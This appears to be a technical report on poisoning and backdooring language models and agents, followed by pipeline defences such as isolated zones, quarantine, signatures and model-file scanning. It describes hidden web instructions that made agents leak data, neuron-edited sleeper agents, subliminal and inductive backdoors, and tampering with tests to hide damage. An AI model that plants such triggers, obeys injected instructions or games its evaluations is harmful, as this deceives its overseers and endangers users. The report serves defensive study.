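For the environment attack, the team hid instructions in a web page or a tool's output. The teacher model read them and leaked the data, producing a poisoned trace without the attacker touching the dataset. But the trigger in this experiment was the hidden instruction itself, and some agents obey such instructions without any poisoning. Before fine-tuning, the student models obeyed them 17% of the time in customer service and 41% on websites. The attack made them obey almost every time, which is somewhat different from training a model to respond to a secret trigger.

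The checkpoint results also call for caution, because the team had poisoned these models heavily. Half or a quarter of the original fine-tuning data was malicious, and the later clean fine-tuning in the customer service test was small (at most 5,000 examples). In the website test, the clean data came from the same collection as the poisoned data, and the backdoor still worked every time.

In the environment attack, the customer service agent's success rate on its real tasks rose from 23% to 44% because most of the traces were useful. This improvement would have reassured developers who were watching only for poor performance.

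In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) describe how poisoned post-training datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents, which routinely run commands on a programmer's machine, to run an attacker's code. A dataset that contains no executable code can still cause code to run later, because the trained agent writes and launches the command itself. Scanning the dataset for malware would not catch this.

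Someone with access to a finished checkpoint may not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that researchers turned a capable agent model into a "sleeper agent" by editing fewer than ten of its neurons. According to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the technique is called Lazarus and requires no retraining. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could identify the unusual weights.

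### Poison that looks harmless

In the attacks above, a reviewer who read the right example would see something wrong, such as a strange command or leaked personal data. Two more recent discoveries involve examples with no such visible sign.

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, gave the teacher a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The effect depends on the two models having the same starting weights. When such a student learns to copy any of the teacher's output, its weights move towards the teacher's, so it can pick up the teacher's other traits.

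This dependence limits an attacker, who has to know which model the victim will fine-tune and have a copy of it. That isn't much of an obstacle with popular open models. A team that fine-tunes a public Qwen checkpoint on downloaded synthetic data written by the same model meets the condition without noticing. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) summarises later work that extended the effect from simple preferences to backdoors and a tendency to cheat on tasks.

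An inductive backdoor relies on what the model already knows. Betley and colleagues, who described it in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), first showed that narrow, harmless examples can change a model's behavior broadly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 names that were current in 1838 but are now out of use. The model then behaved as if it lived in the 19th century in unrelated conversations.

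They then used this kind of generalisation to create a backdoor by training a model on the kindly goals of the robot in the second *Terminator* film. When they told the model that it was 1984, the year in which the first film takes place, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's robot. The training data contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, and the model had inferred both from its knowledge of the films.

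Reading every example would not expose either kind of poison, because each example is harmless on its own. Searching for a known trigger would also fail. However, such attacks are harder to aim, because the attacker has to predict how the victim's model will generalise. Betley and colleagues found that the bird effect was much weaker in open models than in GPT-4.1.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

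Adding clean data does not reliably counter poisoning. Souly and colleagues found that it made little difference. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a study of poison that survives filtering, found that enough trusted clean data could weaken the attack. Clarke and colleagues found cases where adding clean data made the attack work.

Researchers instructed Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to answer only in German and had it write number lists for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that had another name or no name.

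The effect did not come from additional training, since training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German answers. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists raised their rate to 4% at most. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the names from all the examples.

Adding clean data also strengthened hidden behaviours in experiments outside subliminal learning. When models were trained on 600 archaic bird names paired with a user called Michael, at most 10% of their answers to Michael were in a 19th-century style. Adding 20,000 modern bird names paired with other users raised this to 71.9% in Qwen3-8B. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, adding correctly labelled clean images raised a backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%.

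Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the data don't establish which of them goes with German. Training tends to favor the link that needs the smallest change to the weights. That is the link between German and the task, because the task takes up most of the prompt and the name is a single word. An ordinary chat contains no number task, so the model answers in English. Clean lists contain the same task without German, so only the name can explain the difference.

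They put this into a simple formula for the share of the trait that the student shows when the trigger appears:

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

P is the number of poisoned examples and N is the number of clean ones. The value of q ranges from 0 for clean data unrelated to the poisoned task to 1 for clean data that matches it exactly. The constant a represents how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task, and c, which is much larger, represents how strongly it resists linking the trait to the trigger. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and rises to 76% when 100,000 matching clean examples are added. Adding any amount of unrelated clean data (q = 0) leaves L at about 3%.

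The formula reproduces the general shape of the results, but it doesn't explain why a very large amount of poisoned data sometimes works alone, as 50,000 examples did in Google's Gemma-3-4b-it. The language-model experiments used two small models, and none covered pre-training. Unrelated clean data had little or no effect in most tests, so mixing in clean data isn't generally dangerous.

Souly and colleagues may have gotten a different result because of how they built their documents. Each one had normal text before the trigger and gibberish after it, so it already contained the comparison that Clarke's clean lists supplied, and extra clean data would have added nothing.

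The finding means that testing a new dataset on its own can miss a backdoor. A team might fine-tune a small model on the dataset in quarantine, see nothing unusual and admit it. The backdoor could then appear only after the team mixed the dataset with similar data from other suppliers. Testing only the planted examples would be the least informative choice, because in several of these experiments the backdoor stayed hidden when those examples were used alone.

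### Reported cases outside the laboratory

Public evidence of poisoning in real products is thin. The best-known case is the text that Pliny the Liberator planted to weaken the guardrails of DeepSeek's R1. Banerjee and Aarne treat this as a successful backdoor by one person acting alone, but their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, so the main evidence that the text worked comes from the person who planted it. To confirm the backdoor, an investigator would need to find the text in DeepSeek's training data and show that the model wasn't just reading it through a web search. Comparing R1 with a model trained without the text would give stronger evidence, but only DeepSeek could do this.

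In a similar case, a model seems to have learned a trigger without anyone trying to poison it. After xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users reported that typing a short tag associated with Pliny removed its safety limits. The likely explanation is that xAI trains on posts from the social network X, where people had shared many of Pliny's prompts for defeating chatbots, often with that tag. If so, the model learned the trigger because the tag and the behaviour kept appearing together. This explanation fits the way backdoors form, but it is based on the model's behaviour rather than an examination of its data.

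The evidence is more disputed for the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages, apparently for machines more than for human readers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) found such claims in only 5% of answers and references to Pravda sites in 8%. The references appeared mostly in answers on topics that reliable sources had covered little.

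The choice of questions probably accounts for much of the gap, since a test built around the network's false claims will find more of them. Neither study shows that the network changed any model's weights. A chatbot that cites a Pravda page has usually found it while searching the web for an answer. Blocking the site would fix that immediately, but it wouldn't help if the claims were in the weights.

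None of these cases shows an attacker planting a precise, harmful behaviour in a commercial model and then using it, but successful operations might stay secret. Banerjee says the same of sabotage, because victims dislike admitting a compromise and attackers have no reason to announce one.

### Can an attacker rely on the public web?

An attacker who can only publish online has to produce enough documents to affect a model and also get them into its training set. Graf and colleagues estimated how likely text posted in the comment sections of ordinary websites is to get that far. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and simulated planting comments, without posting anything on live sites.

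Only 3.4% of the pages had comments. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and the page quality and language filters from Dolma 3, an open pipeline, let through 5.5% of those. About 0.13% of pages would therefore yield a planted comment in the corpus. To get 250 documents in, an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and 1 million pages, which the team considers feasible with automated posting.

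That estimate may overstate how hard the attack is, because it counts attempts on pages that have no comments. By the same figures, an attacker who skipped those pages would need only about 6,000 comments. But it may also understate the difficulty, because the simulation left out moderators and spam protection, and commercial developers may filter more strictly than Dolma 3 does. Advertisements, another way to put text on other people's pages, failed completely because the crawler never saved their text.

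Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In the team's tests, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks, the kind that had worked with 250 documents. But about two thirds of the false claims written in natural language survived with their meaning intact.

Together, these results make the web a poor route for a precise attack. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, getting the roughly 500,000 documents behind the 92.7% result included would take almost 400 million attempts. Even the 2,500 documents that produced a barely measurable effect would take about 2 million. The attacker would then have to wait months for a model that might have lost the behaviour in later training.

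The figures are less reassuring when attackers can accept failure. Posting text takes little effort, so someone who wants to push a false claim or weaken a safety rule can keep trying across many models. Developers of open datasets publish their filters, so an attacker can check in advance which text would pass. Models for languages with little online text are more vulnerable, because a modest number of pages makes up a larger share of the corpus.

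A supplier faces few of these obstacles. Boisvert and colleagues found that about 100 poisoned traces were enough to create a nearly reliable backdoor in a customer service agent, and a supplier can deliver that many in one file. The traces also arrive late in the pipeline, so little training remains that might weaken their effect. A developer with limited time would do better to inspect purchased traces, downloaded fine-tuning sets and base checkpoints than individual web pages.

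## How are intake, preprocessing, training and validation kept apart?

Developers can limit what a malicious artifact reaches by running each pipeline stage on its own systems, with its own accounts and storage. A malicious package in a training job can then spoil that run, but it can't rewrite the source data or the tests that staff will use to judge the result. If every job could write to the same disk, the package could change the data and tests too.

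### Five zones

OWASP recommends keeping training data in separate areas and giving people access only to the areas they work in. Its examples are areas for externally obtained data, application development, data engineering, training, and data collected while a product is running. Ordinary software teams separate development, testing and production. OWASP notes that this split only partly suits AI because the sensitive data is in development, so the development environment needs further divisions.

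In guidance updated in March 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from seven other countries advise organisations to hold outside data on dedicated isolated systems until it passes tests, and to keep a registry of the model versions they have tested and approved.

Combining these ideas gives a design with five zones.

| Zone | Reads | Writes | Network access | Whose credentials work | What the boundary contains |
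|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Deliveries from outside | Test reports, files awaiting approval | Incoming deliveries only | Intake staff | A file that runs code when staff open it |
| Preprocessing | Approved raw data and scripts | New dataset versions | Internal storage, package mirror | Data engineers and their jobs | A script or package that corrupts its output |
| Training | Approved datasets, code and base checkpoints | Checkpoints and logs | Other training machines, internal storage, package mirror | Training engineers and their jobs | Malicious code in the training job |
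| Validation | Candidate checkpoints, private tests | Scores and signed reports | Internal storage | Evaluation staff | An attempt to hide damage by changing the tests |
| Release registry | Tested checkpoints and their reports | Approved releases, once each | Publishing and product systems | A release program, after two people approve | A swap between testing and release |

The design goes beyond both sources by adding a validation zone, separate credentials for each zone and a rule that files only move forward. OWASP's areas mainly determine which staff can see or change training data, and none of them is for tests or finished models. The Australian guidance recommends measures without setting out what each stage may read or write. OWASP notes that application developers may need to see the real data without needing to change it, so they get a read-only copy instead of their own zone. User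 feedback and other data from running products go to quarantine because outsiders wrote them.

### A purchased dataset, step by step

Suppose a company buys 50,000 traces of customer service agents at work to fine-tune its own agent. Boisvert and colleagues needed about 100 poisoned traces to create a nearly reliable backdoor, so the company can't assume a small change to this data would be harmless.

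The file arrives on a quarantine machine that can't connect to the company's other systems. A program computes the file's hash and compares it with one that the vendor sent separately. The Australian Cyber Security Centre points out that a match doesn't rule out changes made before publication. Staff then open the file in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they delete afterwards. If the file exploits a flaw in the software that reads it, the attacker gains control of a machine that holds no useful keys and can't send anything out.

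Automated tests check the file for executable content and signs of poisoning, and two people read the results. If they approve the file, each signs a statement containing its hash. Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring several people to approve any change to a training dataset, so that one dishonest employee or stolen account can't change it alone. At least one approver should come from outside the team that wants the data, because that team usually has a deadline. The approvals also need to be hard to fake, since LiteLLM's attacker approved the malicious October release with a stolen token. Requiring each approver to touch a physical security key would make this harder.

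A transfer program inside the company's network fetches the file from the quarantine machine, which has no permission to write to internal storage. The program computes the file's hash again and compares it with the signed one, which catches a swap between approval and transfer. At every later boundary, the receiving zone likewise fetches the approved file, and the sending zone can't write to the receiving zone or log in there. An attacker in quarantine could still try to exploit a flaw in the transfer program, so the program should be small and do very little.

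The transfer program saves the purchased file as version 1 in write-once storage, where new files can be added but nobody, not even an administrator, can change or delete them before a set date. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend keeping copies in distant locations and regularly re-hashing them, which would reveal changes made by bypassing the storage software.

A preprocessing worker, a machine that runs the cleaning scripts, opens version 1 through a read-only mount, which lets it read files but not change them. The storage server has to enforce this restriction, because malware with administrator rights on the worker could switch off a setting there. The worker removes duplicates and customers' names, converts the text to tokens and saves the result as version 2. NSA, CISA and partner agencies recommend storing each lasting change as a new entry and having the person who made it sign the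 revision. The entry should record the hashes of both versions, the exact script and its settings.

After a second approval, version 2 becomes available to the training zone. Before the run starts, a launch program checks the certificate of the database that holds the data. The agencies advise aborting the run and auditing the whole database for changes if the check fails. If it passes, the training job reads version 2 through a read-only mount and writes its checkpoints to separate storage.

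The company then archives both versions with the scripts, approvals and logs. If the vendor later discovers that an intruder had access to its systems, the company can find every model trained on the purchased file and rebuild from version 1.

### If a preprocessing worker is compromised

If one of the worker's software packages is malicious, it could add 100 poisoned traces to version 2, or delete examples that teach the agent to protect private information. It could do the same to any other dataset the worker processes. It could also falsify the worker's logs, so the storage server should compute and record the hashes.

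The malware couldn't change version 1 or any other dataset already in write-once storage. It also couldn't approve version 2, edit the training code, reach the tests or send the traces to an outside server.

Short-lived credentials limit the malware further. For AI pipelines, Microsoft recommends managed identities, which are accounts that a cloud platform assigns to a machine or job so that nobody has to put a password in a script. The platform gives the job a temporary key, which might let it read version 1 and write version 2 for one hour. In the October LiteLLM attack, the attacker started testing stolen Amazon credentials up to four and a half hours after uploading the malicious version, and many one-hour keys would have expired by then. But malware that is still running can use the job's current key and request the next one.

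The company can find the altered traces by processing version 1 again on a clean worker and comparing the hashes of the two outputs. This works only if the script always produces the same output from the same input, so programmers have to fix the order of the records and any random seeds. The clean worker should use different package versions where possible, because the same malicious package could produce the same poisoned output twice.

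Repeating the work takes little compute for 50,000 traces but a lot for trillions of tokens. A developer could reprocess a random sample instead, but the chance of detecting poison depends on how many files the attacker altered. Suppose the developer reprocesses 50 files from a corpus of 1,000. The chance of missing every poisoned file is about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰) if the attacker altered 100 files, but 95% if the attacker altered only one. Sampling is therefore good at catching faulty scripts, which tend to affect many files, but much worse at catching a careful attacker.

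### Blocking outgoing traffic

The preprocessing and training zones have no direct connection to the internet. A firewall blocks all outgoing traffic except to a short list of approved services, as Microsoft recommends for training workspaces. This keeps malware from sending out stolen keys or downloading more code. The malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning had to download Bun from GitHub before they could run their main program, so the firewall would have stopped them unless GitHub was on the approved list.

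The firewall also has to cover traffic that administrators may not think of as a way to send data out. The fake torchtriton package sent stolen files through DNS lookups, the requests computers make to find a website's address. A training network can prevent this by using a name server that looks up only the addresses of internal machines.

Training jobs still need outside packages, which they install only from a mirror that holds approved packages at fixed versions. Microsoft recommends private package registries and pinned versions as a defence against dependency confusion, the method used in the torchtriton attack. Installing only from the mirror prevents a public package from being installed in place of an internal one, as long as the mirror never fetches an outside package that has an internal package's name.

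A mirror can also delay new versions. The malicious releases in the five package compromises described earlier were each available for about five days or less, so a seven-day delay would have kept them all out. This protection depends partly on other people installing the packages first and noticing the problem. The same delay would not have stopped the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used on most Linux systems, which went unnoticed for about five weeks in 2024. The mirror itself is a weak point because it communicates with both the internet and the internal network, and OpenAI has had a failure that involved one.

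Separate networks don't help much if one account controls them all. Servers have management processors that can restart a machine or reinstall its software regardless of what the operating system allows. The Australian Cyber Security Centre therefore recommends separate management networks with their own logins and audits. Cloud accounts need the same care, because a stolen token with owner-level access could let an intruder change the permissions of all five zones. LiteLLM lost a similar token for its code.

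### Who keeps the tests

A person who can change both the training data and the tests can hide the damage they do to the model. Suppose an attacker has trained the customer service agent to reveal private information after a trigger, and 12 of the 1,000 test conversations happen to contain text close enough to the trigger to activate it. If the attacker can also edit the test files, they can delete those 12 conversations, and the agent will pass. They could also lower the previous model's recorded scores to hide a drop in quality. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a comparison is invalid if someone has poisoned the reference data too.

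Microsoft describes how a model might do well in automated tests and then fail badly on some subset of real cases because an attacker tampered with the validation data. It recommends using validation sets from two sources, recording their hashes, and blocking the release if results vary by more than a set amount. An attacker would then have to corrupt both sets consistently. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, part of Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues' *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (2026), likewise tells developers to check test datasets and model code for tampering during evaluation.

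Graders, the programs or models that score a model's answers, need the same protection. Editing one line in a grader could turn failures into passes without changing the tests. A grader model can also have a backdoor, particularly if it comes from the same base checkpoint as the model it judges. Using a grader from another developer reduces this risk. OWASP recommends that different people write, review and deploy the material that shapes an agent's behaviour, such as reward functions, and this would be a sensible rule for graders too.

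Training staff shouldn't be able to read the final tests either. Anyone who can read them can add the answers to the training data and raise the score without improving the model. But engineers need to look at failures to fix them. The usual compromise is one set of tests that engineers can read and a private set that evaluators use for the release decision.

Evaluators should test the exact files that the company plans to release. The Apertus team's conversion program dropped a setting after training, so testing the original checkpoint would have missed the problem. In the five-zone design, the validation report contains the hash of the converted package, and the release registry rejects any package with a different hash.

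Some training methods complicate the rule that files only move forward. Instella-MoE's developers used the model's wrong answers to choose its next training examples, so a later stage's output influenced an earlier one. A company can allow this by treating the model checkpoint as a new input to preprocessing, with its own hash and approval. It should not use the private tests to choose the examples, because that would leak information about the tests into training.

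### Poison that passes every boundary

Isolation controls who can change a file, but it does nothing about harmful content that was already there when staff approved it. If 100 of the vendor's 50,000 traces were poisoned before delivery, the hashes would still match at every step, the training job would read the data that the two approvers signed, and the model could learn the backdoor. The write-once storage would preserve the poisoned traces, which would help investigators later.

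RAND's list of pre-training controls reflects this limit. RAND says isolated training environments reduce supply-chain vulnerabilities, faulty security settings and model theft, but doesn't list data poisoning among the threats they address. It does say that restricting access reduces poisoning, since fewer people can then alter the data. RAND orders its controls by how much risk they might remove and puts isolation second, behind anonymising and minimising data. That order covers privacy and theft as well as tampering, so it isn't a ranking of defences against poisoning.

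Clarke and colleagues showed that testing a dataset alone in quarantine can also miss poison that takes effect only after mixing. The company in the example could reduce this risk by running a second test on the mixture it will use for training. That test belongs at the gate between preprocessing and training, because the final mixture doesn't exist before then.

Good records help defend against subliminal learning, which depends on teacher and student having the same starting weights. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model wrote each synthetic example and giving special scrutiny to data from the model that the developer is training. A gate could then hold any dataset written by a model closely related to the one that will learn from it, even if every example looks harmless. However, a dishonest supplier could misreport which model wrote the data.

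### What separation costs

Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of these measures reduce productivity, and that this keeps companies from adopting them. A researcher who wants to try a new package or dataset may have to wait days for approval, and repeated delays lead people to look for ways around the system. Companies could reserve the full process for training runs that could lead to a release. Researchers could run other experiments on public data in a looser environment with no access to private data or release systems. Any useful code, data or checkpoint from an experiment would go through quarantine before joining a release run. Quarantine is hardest to enforce when an experimental checkpoint turns out unexpectedly well after weeks of training, because the team will want to skip the checks.

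Delays also make software and data older, which is a minor problem for pre-training data because training takes weeks or months. It can be dangerous for software, since a seven-day delay holds back security fixes such as the one in PyTorch 2.6.0. Mirrors therefore need a faster route for urgent fixes, with an extra person reviewing each one.

Five zones need more machines, storage and administrators than one. The extra dataset copies take up a manageable amount of storage. Instella-MoE's 7.1 trillion pre-training tokens would take up about 28 terabytes at four bytes each, so several versions would fit on an ordinary storage system. Recording the training itself takes much more space. Banerjee and Aarne suggest saving a snapshot at every training step but acknowledge that storage would become a bottleneck. A model with 16 billion weights takes up about 32 gigabytes at two bytes per weight,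 so saving it after each of 100,000 updates would take about 3.2 petabytes, not counting the other values an auditor would need to reconstruct a step.

Write-once storage can also conflict with a duty to delete. NSA, CISA and partner agencies recommend an append-only database where feasible but accept that organisations may need to remove older material. A person might ask a company to erase their data before the storage allows deletion. The company can encrypt each dataset, or each person's records, with a separate key and destroy that key when the data must be erased. The stored file stays unchanged but can no longer be read.

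Dividing knowledge among teams has less obvious drawbacks. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the people who build one data filter not know how the others work, because an insider who understood them all could write poisoned data that passes every one. They admit that this reduces productivity, which could lead to worse filters, and that it gives more power to the few people who know the whole pipeline. Those people become the best targets for bribery or blackmail. Requiring two of them to approve each change reduces the risk, although it doesn't help if the two collude.

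OWASP also suggests hardware features that hide training data and weights from engineers, even while a job is using them. This makes insider tampering harder, but engineers often find errors by looking at the data. The Apertus team found the leftover instructions in its image captions only by reading what its checkpoints produced. A developer that hides data from most engineers should let a few people read samples of it.

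A team of five can't staff five zones, but it could start with a quarantine machine, write-once storage for raw data, and a private set of tests that only one person can change. The team would then have a clean copy of the data to return to and tests that a compromised training job can't alter. These measures are probably worth the trouble because removing poison from a trained model is so difficult. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also says prevention is often more effective than detection for risks to data.

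### What agencies and the law ask for

Official guidance agrees on much of this but rarely requires it. NSA, CISA and partner agencies give the most specific instructions on storage. Besides the signed database and the certificate check, they recommend quantum-resistant digital signatures and want dataset and model providers to certify that their products contain no known compromised data. This certification is a weak promise, because a provider can honestly certify a dataset that contains poisoned data it hasn't found.

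ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2025), a European standard for AI security, uses stronger language. Developers "shall" create dedicated environments for development and model tuning, with technical controls that keep them separate and give each user only the access they need. The stated reason is confidentiality, since non-public training data must stay inside those environments. The separation also makes tampering harder. The requirement applies to organisations that choose to follow the standard or whose customers demand it.

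NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A, 2024) extends the US government's general advice on secure software to AI. It adds the practice of confirming the integrity of training, testing, fine-tuning and alignment data before using it. The first task is to analyse the data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering. Including test data is important because many developers protect it less carefully than training data or weights.

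NIST has been slower to produce detailed controls. In early 2026 it was still collecting comments on an outline for predictive AI, with a first public draft to follow. NIST (2025) said on the project's page, last updated in January 2026, that it would map its main security catalogue to the practices for AI developers if resources allowed.

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data and pre-trained components, explicitly including poisoning. It doesn't mention zones, write-once storage or separate tests. A provider could use the five-zone design to help meet the requirement, but a regulator might also accept another approach.

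The duty does not apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment postponing it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The first, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

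Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, so it doesn't directly apply to a company that only trains a general-purpose model. Article 55, which already applies, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it doesn't mention poisoning.

### What leading laboratories disclose

Public evidence about leading laboratories is limited and mostly concerns theft. In 2024, OpenAI described a research network that blocks outgoing traffic by default and requires several people to approve access to stored weights. Anthropic reported similar controls in 2025, including limits on how much data can leave its systems. RAND wrote in a report on protecting research insights that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures in its lower security levels. This guess concerns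 keeping secrets, not preventing changes to data.

Some of these controls also protect integrity. Requiring a second person's approval to open the weight storage makes it harder for an intruder to replace a checkpoint. Limits on outgoing data can stop someone from copying out hundreds of gigabytes of weights, but not from adding 100 traces to a dataset. Neither company's description gives much detail about who can change the training data or the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether one stolen account would be enough to change both.

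## What do scans, signatures and records of origin prove about an artifact?

People approving an artifact at a promotion gate usually can't read all of it, so they rely on narrow checks. A format check shows whether loading a file can run code, and a signature shows whose key signed it. Neither shows what a model has learned or what a model would learn from a dataset.

### Inside a promotion gate

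*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that an artifact must pass before it enters a training, fine-tuning or deployment environment. The producer supplies two sets of claims with the artifact. Training claims describe how it was made, including hashes of the datasets, the exact version of the code, the installed packages and the random seeds. Release claims give the information needed to use it safely, including its file format, any custom code, earlier scan results and the permissions it needs, such as network access.

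The gate first checks the file format. It rejects formats that can run code during loading, such as pickle, or allows only a restricted way of loading them. Next, it verifies any signatures and attestations. These contain the artifact's hash, so an attacker can't reuse a genuine attestation for a different file. A scanner then searches packages and model files for malicious code without running them.

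An organisation with the right tools can add a sandbox run, which loads the artifact in an isolated environment and records what happens. Warning signs include connections to outside servers, new programs starting and unexpected changes to files. Tan and colleagues make this step optional because a robust sandbox takes a lot of engineering. Finally, the gate allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact and records why.

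In one example, a team downloads a checkpoint and tokenizer from a public model platform for fine-tuning. The files are unsigned, and the checkpoint's format can run code. The gate applies its format rule, and a scanner extracts and inspects any scripts. The gate then quarantines the files because there is too little evidence about them. Its record lists the missing claims, the scanner's findings and possible remedies, such as converting the checkpoint to an approved format or obtaining a signature and provenance. If the team also runs the checkpoint in a sandbox and sees it try to contact an outside server, the gate can block the checkpoint.

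A careful team would want both conversion and a signature, because conversion removes the code without establishing the model's origin, and a file can still run code even when a signature identifies its publisher.

The paper is a proposal with no measured results. Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate on fake packages, malicious models and backdoored checkpoints, and to count the attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything would score perfectly on that count, so they also plan to measure false positives on harmless artifacts. The false positive rate will probably determine whether anyone uses the gate. Training records are often incomplete, so a strict gate would hold up many harmless models.

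### Formats that hold only numbers

Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, is the usual replacement for pickle. The file begins with a header that lists each array of weights by name, number type, shape and position. The rest is raw numbers, which a program loads by copying them into memory. The format lacks the feature that makes pickle dangerous, which is the ability to name a function for the program to call. An attacker would therefore need a bug in the loading software to run code.

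This protection covers only the weights file. The same repository may contain Python files or a chat template that can run code. The format also doesn't protect against backdoors in the model's learned behaviour, because these consist of ordinary weights. Converting a backdoored pickle checkpoint to safetensors produces a file that is safe to load but has the same backdoor.

Converting a pickle file requires opening it, so the conversion belongs in the quarantine zone. Conversion also complicates record-keeping, because the new file has a different hash and the original publisher's signature no longer matches it. The team has to check that signature before converting the file, then sign its own statement linking the old hash to the new one.

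A gate that banned pickle would have rejected many popular models in 2025. *PickleBall* (2025), a study of safer ways to load pickle files, found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used the format. Restricted loading failed on 15% of those models, so it isn't always an option either.

### What scanners find and miss

A model scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and checks the functions they name against a list of dangerous ones. This works well against attackers who use an obvious function, such as one that runs system commands. However, Python and its packages contain a great many functions, and some that aren't on the list can be made to do the same thing.

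*The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) identified 133 functions that an attacker could use in a pickle file. Nearly all of them got past the scanners tested, and even the best scanner missed 89%. The paper also identified 22 ways that five AI frameworks load pickle data, 19 of which existing scanners missed completely. The researchers studied the scanners to find gaps, so the miss rate for ordinary malware is probably much lower, but a state-backed attacker would make the same effort.

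The alternative is to list what a harmless model needs and reject everything else. PickleBall does this by analysing the source code of the library that made the model to work out which functions its files can legitimately call. It rejected every malicious model in its test set, including some that scanners had missed, but loaded only 79.8% of the harmless ones. Checking one in five by hand is probably worth it for a team that downloads a few models a month, but isn't feasible for a platform that hosts over a million.

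A clean scan is therefore useful mainly for ruling out known attacks. It shouldn't be the reason for letting an unsigned pickle file into the training zone, especially if a safetensors version of the same model exists.

### When the content behind a link changes

A matching hash shows that a file is the same one somebody examined earlier. With a hash function such as SHA-256, making a second file with the same hash should be practically impossible. But the hash doesn't show whether the original file was harmless.

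A hash of a dataset file doesn't cover data that the file only links to. OWASP gives the example of LAION-400M, which consists of captions and links to about 400 million images on other people's websites. A matching hash shows that the list of links hasn't changed, but the images can change at any time, and each team that uses the dataset downloads them again.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* that an attacker with $60 could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M in 2022, or about 40,000 images, by buying expired domains that the dataset linked to.

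The dataset's publisher can prevent this by storing a hash of each image next to its link. The downloading program then recomputes each hash and discards any image that doesn't match. OWASP recommends hashing individual entries. But websites often resize or recompress images, and either change produces a new hash even though the picture looks the same.

Rejecting every file that fails a hash check can be very wasteful. Carlini and colleagues checked Conceptual Captions, a Google dataset of about 3.3 million images, against hashes of the originals. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those available, though most of the changes were probably harmless. A looser comparison that tolerates resizing would keep more images but would also give an attacker some room to alter them.

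A team can avoid the repeated loss by downloading the images once, screening them and keeping its own copy with new hashes. It must still decide what to do about mismatches in that first download. For a dataset of hundreds of millions of images, discarding every mismatch may take the least work, but it removes more images from sites that change often, which could skew the data.

### Signatures, attestations and bills of materials

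A hash is only useful if it reaches the user by a route the attacker doesn't control. If a website lists the hash beside the download, someone who breaks into the site can replace both. Digital signatures solve this problem by having the publisher sign the hash with a private key, so that anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. A valid signature proves that somebody with access to the private key signed that exact file, but not that the signer was honest or was the key's rightful owner.

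Many open-source projects sign their work with Sigstore, so publishers don't have to guard a private key for years. The publisher or an automated build system logs in to prove its identity and gets a certificate that is valid for a few minutes. Sigstore records the signature in a public log that users can add to but nobody can delete from. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes how the log lets outsiders check both the identity and the artifact. Project owners who check the log can also discover signatures they didn't make.

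An attestation adds information about how the artifact was produced. In the widely used in-toto format, an attestation has a subject, which is the artifact's name and hash, and a predicate, which contains claims such as the source code version and the build commands. A signature covers both. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) explains that in-toto also lets a project owner specify which steps must happen, in what order and who may carry them out. For example, a company could require that every training dataset pass through the approved cleaning script under a preprocessing account. The gate would then reject a dataset that skipped this step, even if all its signatures were valid.

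SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of grades for the process that builds a software package. At build level 1, the package has a record of its origin, called provenance. At level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs that record. Level 3 requires the service to isolate builds from each other, so that a build can't reach the signing key or alter the files another build will use. SLSA (2026) explains that level 2 is good protection against dependency confusion, because a stranger who registers a company's package name can't produce provenance from the company's repository.

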